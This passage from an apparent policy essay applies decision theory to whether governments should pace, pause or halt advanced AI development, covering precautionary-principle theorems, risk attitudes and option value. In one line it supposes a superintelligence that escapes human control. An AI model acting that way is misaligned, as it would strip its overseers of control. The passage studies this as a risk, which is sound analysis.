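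The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle applies when an activity could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. People should then phase out the activity or restrict it significantly, using the least burdensome measures that work and keeping them proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is. Under this version, a halt would be excessive if pacing were enough to deal with the threat.

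### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Gardiner requires that the likelihoods be unknown, or that any estimates be extremely insecure. The disagreement over how hard alignment is seems to meet this condition. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it does, since they are nearly certain of disaster, but they don't need maximin to oppose building superintelligence. A better objection is that maximin discards useful information when advisers can rule out probabilities below 0.1 and above 0.6.

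The decision makers must also care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. This is the most disputed condition. For people alive today, Bostrom compares 40 more years of life with about 1,400, and few people with a fatal illness would call the difference minor. Someone who takes the impersonal standpoint could more easily regard the gains from arriving a few decades sooner as small. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition in terms of incommensurability, so it holds if some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. But people who favour fast development think that gains can outweigh a small risk of extinction.

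A halt might not guarantee a minimum outcome. It scores 30 in both states of the three-path example only because the example leaves out rivals who secretly keep building and authorities who abuse their enforcement powers.

Gardiner's next condition is that the options maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. Hardly anyone disputes that fast development meets this condition, because it might lead to extinction. The cautious option's own result must also be acceptable, and people dispute whether it is. A healthy 30-year-old may find another few decades without superintelligence tolerable, while someone who will die without a new treatment may not.

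Finally, the threats must be realistic. The legal scholar John McGinnis called regulation against AI's existential threat a "folly" in the title of a 2022 chapter. The threat has become harder to dismiss now that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic take it seriously. But the dangers of restraint must also be realistic, and some of them are.

Gardiner thinks that people who disagree about climate precautions mostly disagree about whether his conditions hold, and the same appears to be true of AI. In *There is no core to precaution*, the philosopher Mariam Thalos doubts that any single rule can capture precaution and points instead to the varied practices of navigators. Gardiner's conditions still help identify where people disagree. If the benefits of superintelligence matter a great deal, his principle gives no reason to halt.

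### Peterson's impossibility argument

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two impossibility theorems. The more powerful one assumes that if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the safer act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither has a negligible probability. He thinks every advocate of precaution must accept this weak condition.

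Peterson also assumes that likelihood and desirability can be traded off. If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would compensate exactly. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates this with a gamble that has equal chances of winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving 0.1 of probability from winning 10 to winning 5 lowers the gamble's expected value by 0.5, and moving 0.1 from losing 10 to losing 5 restores it.

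Peterson adds two standard assumptions. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and nobody may prefer an act to one whose outcomes are at least as good in every state. These assumptions contradict the weak condition on precaution, and Peterson concludes that precaution should be abandoned.

The first of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that Peterson's framework needs a list of possible outcomes, although precaution matters most when nobody can write one. For example, people who used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators did not foresee that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

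Boyer-Kassem also objects that the trade-off assumption makes fatal and non-fatal outcomes commensurable, which advocates of precaution deny. More generally, the assumption implies that gains elsewhere could offset any kind of loss. If this objection succeeds, Peterson's result depends on the complete ranking that plural values and imprecise probabilities give us reason to doubt.

The third objection is that Peterson's condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Method X would kill the team in any of five states of the world, each with a probability of about 5%, while method Y would kill them in one state with a probability of 15%. Method X is more dangerous overall, with about a 25% chance of killing the team, but under Peterson's condition they should choose it because 5% is lower than 15%.

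### Stewart's generalisation

Stewart (2025) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the conflict between the precautionary principle and trade-offs does not depend on a complete ranking. He replaces preferences with a choice function, C, which takes any menu of options and returns the acceptable ones, always at least one. If C({X, Y}) = {X}, only X is acceptable in a choice between X and Y. If C({X, Y}) = {X, Y}, both are acceptable, but they may be unranked rather than equally good. Some pairs of events may also be unranked in likelihood, meaning that neither is more likely and they are not equally likely.

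Stewart's first theorem is that two conditions on C are inconsistent.

- **Precaution:** in a choice between two options, the one more likely to lead to a catastrophe is unacceptable. If a catastrophe is equally likely on both, both are acceptable.
- **Covariance:** if two options differ only in that one makes a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely, only that option is acceptable.

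To see why, consider two AI paths, and suppose that extinction and permanent dictatorship are both catastrophes but extinction is worse.

| Path | State 1 (90%) | State 2 (7%) | State 3 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Success | Dictatorship | Extinction |
| Y | Success | Extinction | Dictatorship |

Paths X and Y both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the precaution condition makes both acceptable. But X is Y with the outcomes of states 2 and 3 swapped, and the swap makes extinction less likely, so covariance makes only X acceptable. The set of acceptable paths, C({X, Y}), would then have to be both {X, Y} and {X}, which is impossible.

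Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution might drop the requirement that both options be acceptable when a catastrophe is equally likely under each. This removes the contradiction and seems to give up little, since someone can be determined to avoid catastrophes and still care which one happens.

The second theorem is harder to avoid. Its precautionary condition applies to options X and Y that each have exactly one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is more choiceworthy than the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. If Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in its catastrophe, Y is unacceptable. The trade-off condition requires only that, for at least one pair of options X and Y with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely, Y is acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe.

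These conditions contradict each other because the first forbids what the second allows. Boyer-Kassem had already suggested that precaution and trade-offs clash directly. Stewart adds that the trade-off condition requires neither a common scale nor exact compensation, so it avoids Steel's objection that any claim about which gain precisely offsets a greater risk is arbitrary.

For example, path X might have a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of curing most diseases, while path Y has a 3% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of the same cures. If neither happens, ordinary progress continues on both paths. If 3% counts as sufficiently more likely than 1%, anyone who considers Y even permissible must reject the precautionary condition.

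Incommensurability may even make the conflict harder to avoid. Under E-admissibility, a government that accepts more valuations may find more risky paths acceptable.

Advocates of precaution must therefore either deny that any benefit justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe or allow exceptions to precaution. They can also stop using the principle to choose between options, and use it instead to decide how much evidence regulators should demand. The Rio version is compatible with both theorems because it only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

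Boyer-Kassem's other two objections have less force against Stewart. Stewart allows the outcomes to be vague and open to revision, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use if nobody can specify them at all. This reply is reasonable for AI, since campaigners usually name the catastrophe they fear. The nuclear example also fails against Stewart's second precautionary condition, which adds up all the states in which the team dies and so favours method Y.

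The precautionary principle can also cause problems across several decisions. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that the principle might permit each of several chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals do not interact. A regulator who approved AI systems one at a time could face the same problem.

### Trade-offs first or catastrophe first

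Stewart suggests that decision makers apply the two kinds of reasoning in turn. They first discard every option that is not E-admissible, meaning best on at least one accepted view. They then use gamma-maximin to choose the remaining option with the best worst case.

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel reverse the order. Their rule, as Stefánsson presents it, scores each outcome twice. The score u₁ is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, while u₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. If EU₁ and EU₂ are the expected values of these scores, B is better than A when

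EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

Since EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, the rule minimises that probability and uses ordinary benefits only to break ties. It is called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second. The rule allows no trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, whereas Stewart's rule allows them but does not give precaution priority.

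The rules can give different answers in both earlier examples. In the treaty example, the treaty and the trusted developer each score 100 or 0, depending on whether rival states cooperate, while the safe path always scores 45.

| Rule | Fast, paced or halt | Treaty, trusted developer or safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Halt | Safe |
| Stewart's rule | Halt | Treaty or trusted developer |
| Catastrophe first | Halt, if −20 is a catastrophe | Safe, if 0 is a catastrophe |

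All three of the original paths are E-admissible, so Stewart's rule selects halting, as plain gamma-maximin does. The catastrophe-first rule also selects halting if the paced path's score of −20 in the hard state counts as catastrophic. If only −100 counts as catastrophic, the rule excludes the fast path and compares the other two by ordinary expected value. On the second valuation, it then selects pacing when p is below 0.5, so the choice again depends on p, which the advisers dispute.

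In the treaty example, Stewart's rule discards the safe path because it is never best, and then cannot decide between the other two, each of which might be worth only 10. The government thus gives up a guaranteed 45. Stewart's rule departs from gamma-maximin only when it excludes gamma-maximin's choice in this way, because both rules select that choice if it is E-admissible. Anyone who prefers Stewart's rule therefore has to defend these exclusions.

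The best defence of excluding the safe path is again the coin toss between the other two paths, which is always worth 50. The coin toss ties for best when the chance of cooperation is 0.5, so Stewart's rule would select it. Without the coin toss, excluding the safe path seems a fault, since precaution is supposed to protect people who cannot tell which of two gambles will fail.

The rule also makes the result depend on the order in which the government compares its options. If it first compares the treaty with the safe path, both are E-admissible and gamma-maximin selects the safe path. The safe path then beats the trusted developer in the same way. But if the government considers all three together, the rule excludes the safe path. Stewart values path independence, the absence of such order effects, as a way to prevent manipulation. E-admissibility and gamma-maximin are each path independent,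 but their combination is not. With several valuations, gamma-maximin also needs a common scale.

The catastrophe-first rule has its own problems, which Stefánsson illustrates with a pandemic. Suppose that a certain number of patients in intensive care counts as a catastrophe, and that experts predict one fewer than that without a lockdown. A large enough economic gain could then justify avoiding a lockdown. But if an unreliable expert predicts one more patient than the others do, no economic gain could justify it, because there is now some chance of a catastrophe. Making the threshold vague avoids this result, but Stefánsson argues that the rule then permits cycles of choices or leaves the government with no permissible option.

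Extinction is easier to define than hospital overcrowding, but its probability still varies by degrees. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but this rule would have forbidden the experiment if there was any chance they were right, however large its benefits. Regulators could ignore risks below some small probability, but then a tiny increase that crossed that threshold would be enough to forbid a project regardless of its benefits.

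Bartha and DesRoches reply that the rule can work well in practice when probabilities and values are too uncertain for an expected-value calculation, and Stefánsson agrees that it may. But to apply the rule, advisers still have to judge which path is less likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose they accept any chance of catastrophe from 2% to 30% for halting and any chance from 5% to 25% for pacing. Neither path is safer under all the accepted probabilities, so the rule cannot rank them.

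### Catastrophic risks of restraint

Sunstein has long objected that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid the measures they require, because those measures carry risks too. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might fail to save it, or might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway. In every case, it would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst case is −12, against −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Supporters of each rule have called theirs the precautionary one.

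People invoke the risk of disaster both for and against a halt to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a globally enforced halt. It recommends conservative limits because nobody knows which capabilities would prove catastrophic. Amodei also appeals to disaster in arguing against a pause, since he fears that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Other opponents stress ordinary harms. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin listed ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI.

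Some advocates of a halt acknowledge its dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and concedes that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends. It argues that careful design and enforcement by many states would reduce this risk. For now, it mainly recommends that humanity preserve the option to halt.

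Steel answers the general objection by requiring a precaution to pass the same test used to justify it. If a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough reason to reject fast development, it is also enough reason to reject a ban enforced by a single unaccountable power. A temporary pause that several states verify together might pass. The requirement helps separate better forms of restraint from worse ones, but it may leave no acceptable option if every path could plausibly end in catastrophe.

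Another answer is to compare the catastrophes. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha extend the catastrophe-first rule to cases with several catastrophic risks. According to Stefánsson, their model minimises the expected number of equally bad catastrophes or, if nothing after a catastrophe matters, the probability that one occurs. This doesn't require weighing extinction against ordinary benefits, so the rule can avoid paralysis and still put avoiding catastrophe first. But people disagree about whether permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, and that disagreement may leave two paths unranked.

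Even the proposed agreement relies on trade-offs. It says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough, and recommends that world leaders weigh the likelihood and size of the risks and benefits for different lengths of pause. Leaders cannot follow this sensible advice if they treat any chance of extinction as decisive.

### Precaution as risk avoidance

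Lara Buchak bases precaution on people's attitudes to risk, which leaves room for trade-offs. Someone choosing between music school and law school may know how much they would enjoy each career and how likely they are to succeed, and still have to decide how much to care about the chance of failure. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, holds that many attitudes are reasonable. For an option with a worse outcome w and a better outcome b, her formula is

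value = w + r(q) × (b − w),

where q is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², a 10% chance of a musical career worth 10 is worth only 0.1, while a 99% chance of a legal career worth 1 is worth about 0.98. Expected value would have slightly favoured music, by 1 to 0.99.

Buchak thinks that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person could be. A driver who finds the seat belts broken should fix them before collecting the passengers, even if the passengers would have preferred to arrive on time. Since nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, climate policy should give much more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones.

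In Buchak's example, drastic warming has a value of −10,000 for future people. Unrestricted industry brings a 5% chance of drastic warming and a value of 500 otherwise. Limiting emissions reduces the chance to 1%, but the value is 0 otherwise. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. With the risk function r(q) = q^2.5, which Buchak considers close to the limit of reasonable caution, limiting emissions ranks higher, at about −248 compared with −764.

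Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome. On her view, large enough benefits can justify a greater risk of catastrophe, so she gives up the strict priority of avoiding catastrophe and can accept Peterson's conditions on rational choice. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. Risk avoidance gives a reason for caution even when everyone agrees on the odds.

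We can apply the same function to the three AI paths. The table shows which path ranks highest at each value of p, the probability that alignment is hard.

| Valuation and method | Fast is best | Paced is best | Halt is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, expected value | p below 0.43 | p above 0.43 | Never |
| First, risk-avoidant | p below 0.20 | p above 0.20 | Never |
| Second, expected value | p below 0.20 | p from 0.20 to 0.50 | p above 0.50 |
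| Second, risk-avoidant | p below 0.09 | p from 0.09 to 0.24 | p above 0.24 |

Risk avoidance strengthens the case for caution but does not settle the choice. The fast path is no longer best on the second valuation at any probability the advisers accept (0.1 to 0.6), but it is still best on the first valuation when p is below 0.20. Buchak's method gives one number for each valuation and probability, so it can't resolve disagreements about which valuation or probability to use. She also leaves open how groups should choose when probabilities are imprecise.

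Buchak also leaves open the case in which wonderful results would go to present people who are willing to take risks, and terrible ones to future people. Fast AI development could be such a case if many people alive today would accept a large risk for a chance at a much longer life, though they might die in a catastrophe too. Her argument is also harder to apply to extinction, because it depends on what future people could reasonably complain about, and extinction would leave no future people. It is more convincing as a reason to avoid a permanent dictatorship, because later generations would have to live under it.

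## Option value: when waiting is worth its cost

A government that cannot choose between fast and slower AI development may want to postpone the decision. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when postponing is worthwhile. Their answer depends on option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information. Waiting can have the higher expected value, so this argument, unlike Buchak's argument for precaution, does not require any special aversion to risk.

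### The results of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects that permanently destroy a natural environment before anyone knows how valuable it will prove. They showed that approving such a project whenever its expected net benefit is positive, as analysts usually would, understates the case for preservation if more information will arrive later. Leaving a valley undammed for a year lets planners use what they learn in that time to decide whether to dam it, an option they lose once they build. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some degree. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

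The prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting, but waiting is not always best. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original paper's warning that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility reduces the benefit of acting now, but the remaining benefit may still be large enough to justify it.

### Building now or waiting

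Suppose a government must decide whether to let developers build a powerful new AI technology. If the technology is benign, building it is worth 100. If it is hazardous, building it is worth −100, and nobody can undo the damage. The probability that it is hazardous is 0.4, and never building it is worth 0. If the government waits a few years, it will learn whether the technology is hazardous, but the delay reduces the value of a benign technology to 90.

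- **Build now:** 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20
- **Wait and learn:** 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54
- **Wait without learning, then build:** 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 14

Waiting is best only because the government can cancel the project after bad news, which spares it a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.4. An analyst who compared building now only with never building would recommend building, because it is worth 20 and never building is worth 0. So would an analyst who considered waiting but forgot that the government would learn something, because waiting would then be worth only 14.

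### Two ways to measure option value

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how they differ. The quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. It measures how much the information is worth to a government that has already decided to wait.

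The other measure comes from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared investment projects to financial options. Their option value is how much the government gains from being allowed to postpone. It equals the best the government can do if it may build now or later, minus the best it can do if it must build now or never.

Traeger also defines a simple option value, which is the value of being able to build later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

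| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value of building now | 20 − 0 | 20 |
| Simple option value | 14 − 0 | 14 |
| Quasi-option value | 54 − 14 | 40 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 54 − 20 | 34 |

Each measure has its own decision rule. With the quasi-option value, the government should wait if the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value exceeds the net present value. Here the sum is 54 and the net present value is 20, so it should wait. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, it should wait if the value is positive. If the value is zero, postponing adds nothing, and the government can follow the ordinary rule of building if the net present value is positive.

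Even specialists have confused the two. Fisher argued in 2000 that they were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate corrected him five years later. Fisher and Hanemann had earlier found a similar mistake in work by the economist A. M. Freeman, who took the quasi-option value for the net benefit of preservation. The net benefit of waiting can be negative, but the quasi-option value cannot, because a government can always ignore what it learns. Suppose the delay reduced the value of a benign technology to 30 instead of 90. Waiting with learning would be worth 18, and waiting without learning would be worth 0 because the government would never build. The quasi-option value would be 18, but building now would still be better because it is worth 20.

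Fisher and Hanemann describe the quasi-option value as a tax that corrects a short-sighted analysis. An analyst who ignores learning values building now at 20 and waiting at 14, and so prefers to build. A tax of 40 lowers the value of building to −20, which makes waiting better by 34, the true difference. But an analyst who has already counted what the government will learn should not apply the tax, because that would count the learning twice.

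### Conditions for option value

The prospect of learning can justify delay only if three conditions hold. The first is uncertainty. If the government knew that the technology was benign, it would lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing.

The decision must also be irreversible. If the government could shut down a hazardous technology and recover everything it had lost, it could build now and reverse course if the technology proved hazardous. Building now would then be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is better than waiting.

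Finally, the government must be able to learn something that could change its choice. After the delay, building has a positive expected value as long as the chance of a hazard is below 90/190, or about 0.47. Suppose a study could move the estimate only from 0.4 to either 0.35 or 0.45. The government would build in either case, so the study would not change its decision, and waiting for it would have an expected value of 14.

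Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose safety tests detect a hazardous technology with probability s and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 14 + 40s, so it beats building now if the tests catch more than 15% of hazards. This threshold is low because delay reduces the gain only slightly. If delay reduced the gain to 60, the tests would have to catch more than 60% of hazards.

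It is hard to say how much option value matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, found only a handful of studies. One study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about how to value a forest. Another study used a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for giving up the chance to learn more first, and that this compensation was over 75% of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. Neither study tells us much about the size of the effect for AI.

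### Choosing how much to build

The 1974 results apply to all-or-nothing choices and to cases where benefits are proportional to the amount developed. Permitting or forbidding a particular superintelligence is roughly an all-or-nothing choice. But a government can also choose how much computing power to allow or how widely to deploy a system, and the benefits may not be proportional to these amounts. When they are not, the prospect of learning can favour building more.

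In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a condition for telling whether better information raises or lowers the best amount to build now. Let x be the amount built now, and let π be the beliefs the government will hold after the news arrives. The function J(x, π) gives the highest expected value the government can then achieve. Better information never increases the best x if the slope of J with respect to x is concave in π, and never reduces it if that slope is convex in π.

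This happens because better information leads to more varied beliefs. A government that learns nothing still puts the chance of a hazard at 0.4, while one that learns the truth puts it at either 0 or 1. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average output, so the expected benefit of building a little more today falls in the concave case, and by the opposite effect it rises in the convex case.

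Which case applies can depend on people's attitudes to risk. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a model by Gollier, Jullien and Treich in which people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their willingness to gamble a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. When the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, the prospect of learning favours restraint. When it is above 1, the prospect of learning favours doing more now, plausibly because people who expect good information later can adapt better and so have less need to hold back today.

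Narain and colleagues nevertheless think that the irreversibility effect holds widely. They show that several conditions other economists had considered necessary are only sufficient, so the effect may hold without them. They also redefine the effect so that it holds if better information moves the best choice closer to the one that leaves the most flexibility, which need not be the smallest.

Their example is a firm that must buy machines now and can hire workers later, once it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if workers cannot, because workers without machines could not take advantage of a high price. AI safety could be similar. A government that builds testing laboratories and trains inspectors early spends money it cannot recover, but it will be able to respond to more kinds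 of news.

*Preferences Yielding the “Precautionary Effect”* (2009) is less encouraging, concluding that only a restricted class of preferences seems to guarantee the effect for every kind of information. The effect could still occur in most realistic cases without being guaranteed. But anyone who argues from option value for a particular limit on computing power has to show that the effect applies in that case.

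### When waiting also closes options

The OECD chapter points out that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science. But the climate keeps warming while governments wait, and some of the damage is permanent. Analysts can include both effects in the same calculation, but the prospect of learning more is then no longer a clear reason to wait.

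Delaying AI has irreversible costs of both the kinds discussed earlier. The deaths that a benign technology would have prevented are already part of the example, as one reason its value falls from 100 to 90. The example leaves out the possibility that a rival takes advantage of the delay. Suppose there is a probability r that a hostile state builds the technology first and gains permanent control, an outcome worth −100. Waiting and learning is then worth

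54 × (1 − r) − 100r = 54 − 154r.

This is more than 20 only if r is below about 22%. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is therefore a serious objection to waiting if r is that high, but a weak one if r is 2%. The government might also reduce r by negotiating a joint pause, which would be valuable partly because it would make waiting safer.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example assumes that the government learns the truth just by letting time pass. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the resource. Learning by waiting is a more convenient name, provided that waiting includes research. In learning by doing, which they call dependent learning, the information comes only from building or deploying.

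Fisher and Hanemann use oil exploration as an example of learning by doing. If nobody knows whether there is oil under the sea off California, a company has to drill wells to find out. They think such cases are less common than they seem, because the main uncertainty about a project is often what it would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

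AI involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study existing models, improve their tests and examine past accidents without building anything more capable. But they may not be able to find out how a superintelligence behaves without building something close to one. If the government learns nothing while it waits, waiting is worth 14 and building now is worth 20. Building would reveal the truth, but too late for the government to use it.

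A pilot can provide the information at a lower cost. Suppose a small, contained version of the technology reveals whether the full version is hazardous, but causes a loss of 20 if it is. A benign technology is again worth 90 because of the delay. The pilot is worth

0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 20 = 46,

which beats both building now and waiting idly. It would remain better than building now as long as its loss in the hazardous state was below 85. If ordinary research could reveal the same thing, however, waiting for the research would be better still, at 54. So the fact that a pilot would be informative is not enough to justify it, and its supporters also need to show that there is no safer way to learn.

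The case for a pilot depends on how much development is needed to produce the information. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, which makes a very small pilot attractive. Fisher and Hanemann object that larger developments may reveal more, so an intermediate amount could be best. Pilots may work especially badly for superintelligence. If a system becomes dangerous only once it is capable enough to escape human control, small pilots will not reveal the danger, and a pilot large enough to reveal it may cause a catastrophe.

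Businesses face a milder version of this choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skills the firm gains from it are worth more than it costs. The model assumes that AI keeps improving whatever the firm does, so a firm that waits can buy a better system later. This assumption is reasonable for one firm but not for a whole society, because if everyone waited, nobody would build the better systems. Economic models of AI adoption across society differ on the source of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman emphasise what people learn over time, while Gans emphasises what they learn from use.

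### Option value when probabilities are imprecise

Suppose the government's advisers put the chance of a hazard, h, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, as in the example of the three paths. Building now is worth 100 − 200h and waiting to learn is worth 90 − 90h, so waiting is better whenever h is above 1/11, or about 9%. All the advisers should therefore favour waiting, even though their estimates of the danger differ by up to a factor of six. At h = 0.1, however, waiting is worth 81 and building now is worth 80, so a slightly longer delay could make building now better at that estimate and end the agreement.

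Advisers can agree to wait and still disagree about how much to spend on research. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends calculating the value of information separately for each accepted probability and reporting the lowest and highest values. A study that costs less than the lowest value is worth doing under every accepted probability, and one that costs more than the highest is worth doing under none. If the cost falls between the two, the answer depends on which probability one uses.

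For a government that has decided to wait, the value of learning the truth is 100h when h is below about 0.47 and 90 × (1 − h) when h is above it. This value rises from 10 at h = 0.1 to about 47, then falls to 36 at h = 0.6. A study costing 5 is worthwhile on every accepted probability, while one costing 25 is worthwhile only on some. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information is always at an extreme of the accepted set, but the highest may be between the extremes. Someone who checked only 0.1 and 0.6 would wrongly conclude that the information could never be worth more than 36.

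The value of information also depends on the government's decision rule. In the treaty example, learning in advance whether the rival states will cooperate is worth between 10 and 50, depending on which accepted probability one uses. But a government that uses gamma-maximin would take the safe path without the information and get 45. With the information, it could choose correctly between the treaty and the trusted developer and get 100, so the information is worth 55 to it, more than under any accepted probability. Iskandar shows that such results disappear if the decision maker can choose at random. A coin toss between the treaty and the developer guarantees an expected 50, which reduces the value of the information to 50.

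Partial information can seem harmful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who has precise probabilities and maximises expected value. Evidence lets this person choose the best option for each possible finding instead of one option for all of them. They could still choose the same option whatever they learned, so their expected value cannot fall.

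*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem fails for imprecise probabilities. In the paper's example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

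Suppose that before you bet, you can learn which urn the coin selected. You know nothing about what is in that urn, so once you are told, your probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. Under gamma-maximin you would then refuse the bet and get nothing. If you foresee this, you will pay almost 1 to avoid being told.

Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as a flaw in gamma-maximin. They show that maximality, which excludes only dominated options, sometimes permits avoiding free evidence but never requires it. This makes the argument from option value weaker when probabilities are imprecise. A government with precise probabilities can't do worse in expectation by waiting for free information. If its probabilities are imprecise, maximality always permits waiting but may also permit acting now. The urn problem does not arise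 if the government will learn the whole truth, because no range of probabilities will then remain.

### Two valuations that disagree about waiting

So far, the build-or-wait example has used a single valuation. Suppose some advisers accept a second one, in which the loss from a hazardous technology is only 10 because society would eventually recover from most of the damage. If the chance of a hazard is 0.4, whether waiting is better depends on which valuation is used.

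| Choice | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 56 |
| Wait and learn | 54 | 54 |
| Wait without learning, then build | 14 | 50 |

On the second valuation, building now is better by 2. The quasi-option value is still positive at 54 − 50 = 4, but it is too small to offset the loss from delay. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 34 on the first valuation and 0 on the second.

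The advisers would agree about what to do if they knew whether the technology was hazardous, since both valuations favour building a benign technology and abandoning a hazardous one. But they have to decide now whether to wait, and their disagreement still affects that decision because it depends on how bad a hazard would be. Waiting and not waiting are both E-admissible, so neither E-admissibility nor maximality can settle the choice.

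A cheaper delay would restore agreement. Let d be the amount by which delay reduces the value of a benign technology, and let L be the loss from building a hazardous one. Waiting to learn is better than building now if

(1 − h) × d < h × L,

meaning that the expected cost of delay is less than the expected loss it avoids. With h = 0.4, the delay may cost up to about 66.7 on the first valuation but only about 6.7 on the second. Both valuations therefore favour waiting if the delay costs less than about 6.7.

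The table shows the largest loss from delay at which waiting is still better than building now. This limit is even lower if the advisers also disagree about the chance of a hazard.

| Valuation | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (L = 100) | 11.1 | 66.7 | Any cost up to 100 |
| Second (L = 10) | 1.1 | 6.7 | 15 |

If all these views are acceptable, delay is better than building now on every one of them only if it loses less than about 1.1. A two-month delay for a safety test might lose that little, but a ten-year pause would almost certainly lose more. The loss from delay can also differ between valuations, as it does between the person-affecting and impersonal standpoints.

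Option value therefore supports delay on every view only if the losses from delay are small enough on every view. This condition is hard to meet, but it suggests how supporters of a pause could persuade people who don't share their values. They could shorten the pause, let beneficial uses of existing AI continue, or make sure research during the pause is likely to answer the question. Each of these changes would make waiting better on some views without making it worse on others, provided it added no new risks.

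### Deferring because one cannot decide

Waiting has helped in these examples because it reveals facts. People also put off decisions when they have the facts but lack a preference. In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018), Brian Hill calls this an intrinsic source of deferral, since it depends only on the decision maker's attitude to the options available now. On this account, Bewley's rule of staying with the status quo is a way of deferring to nature.

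*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) defines a person as indecisive between two options if they would strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. This definition makes indecision observable. When people are forced to choose, they always pick something and may appear to have a preference.

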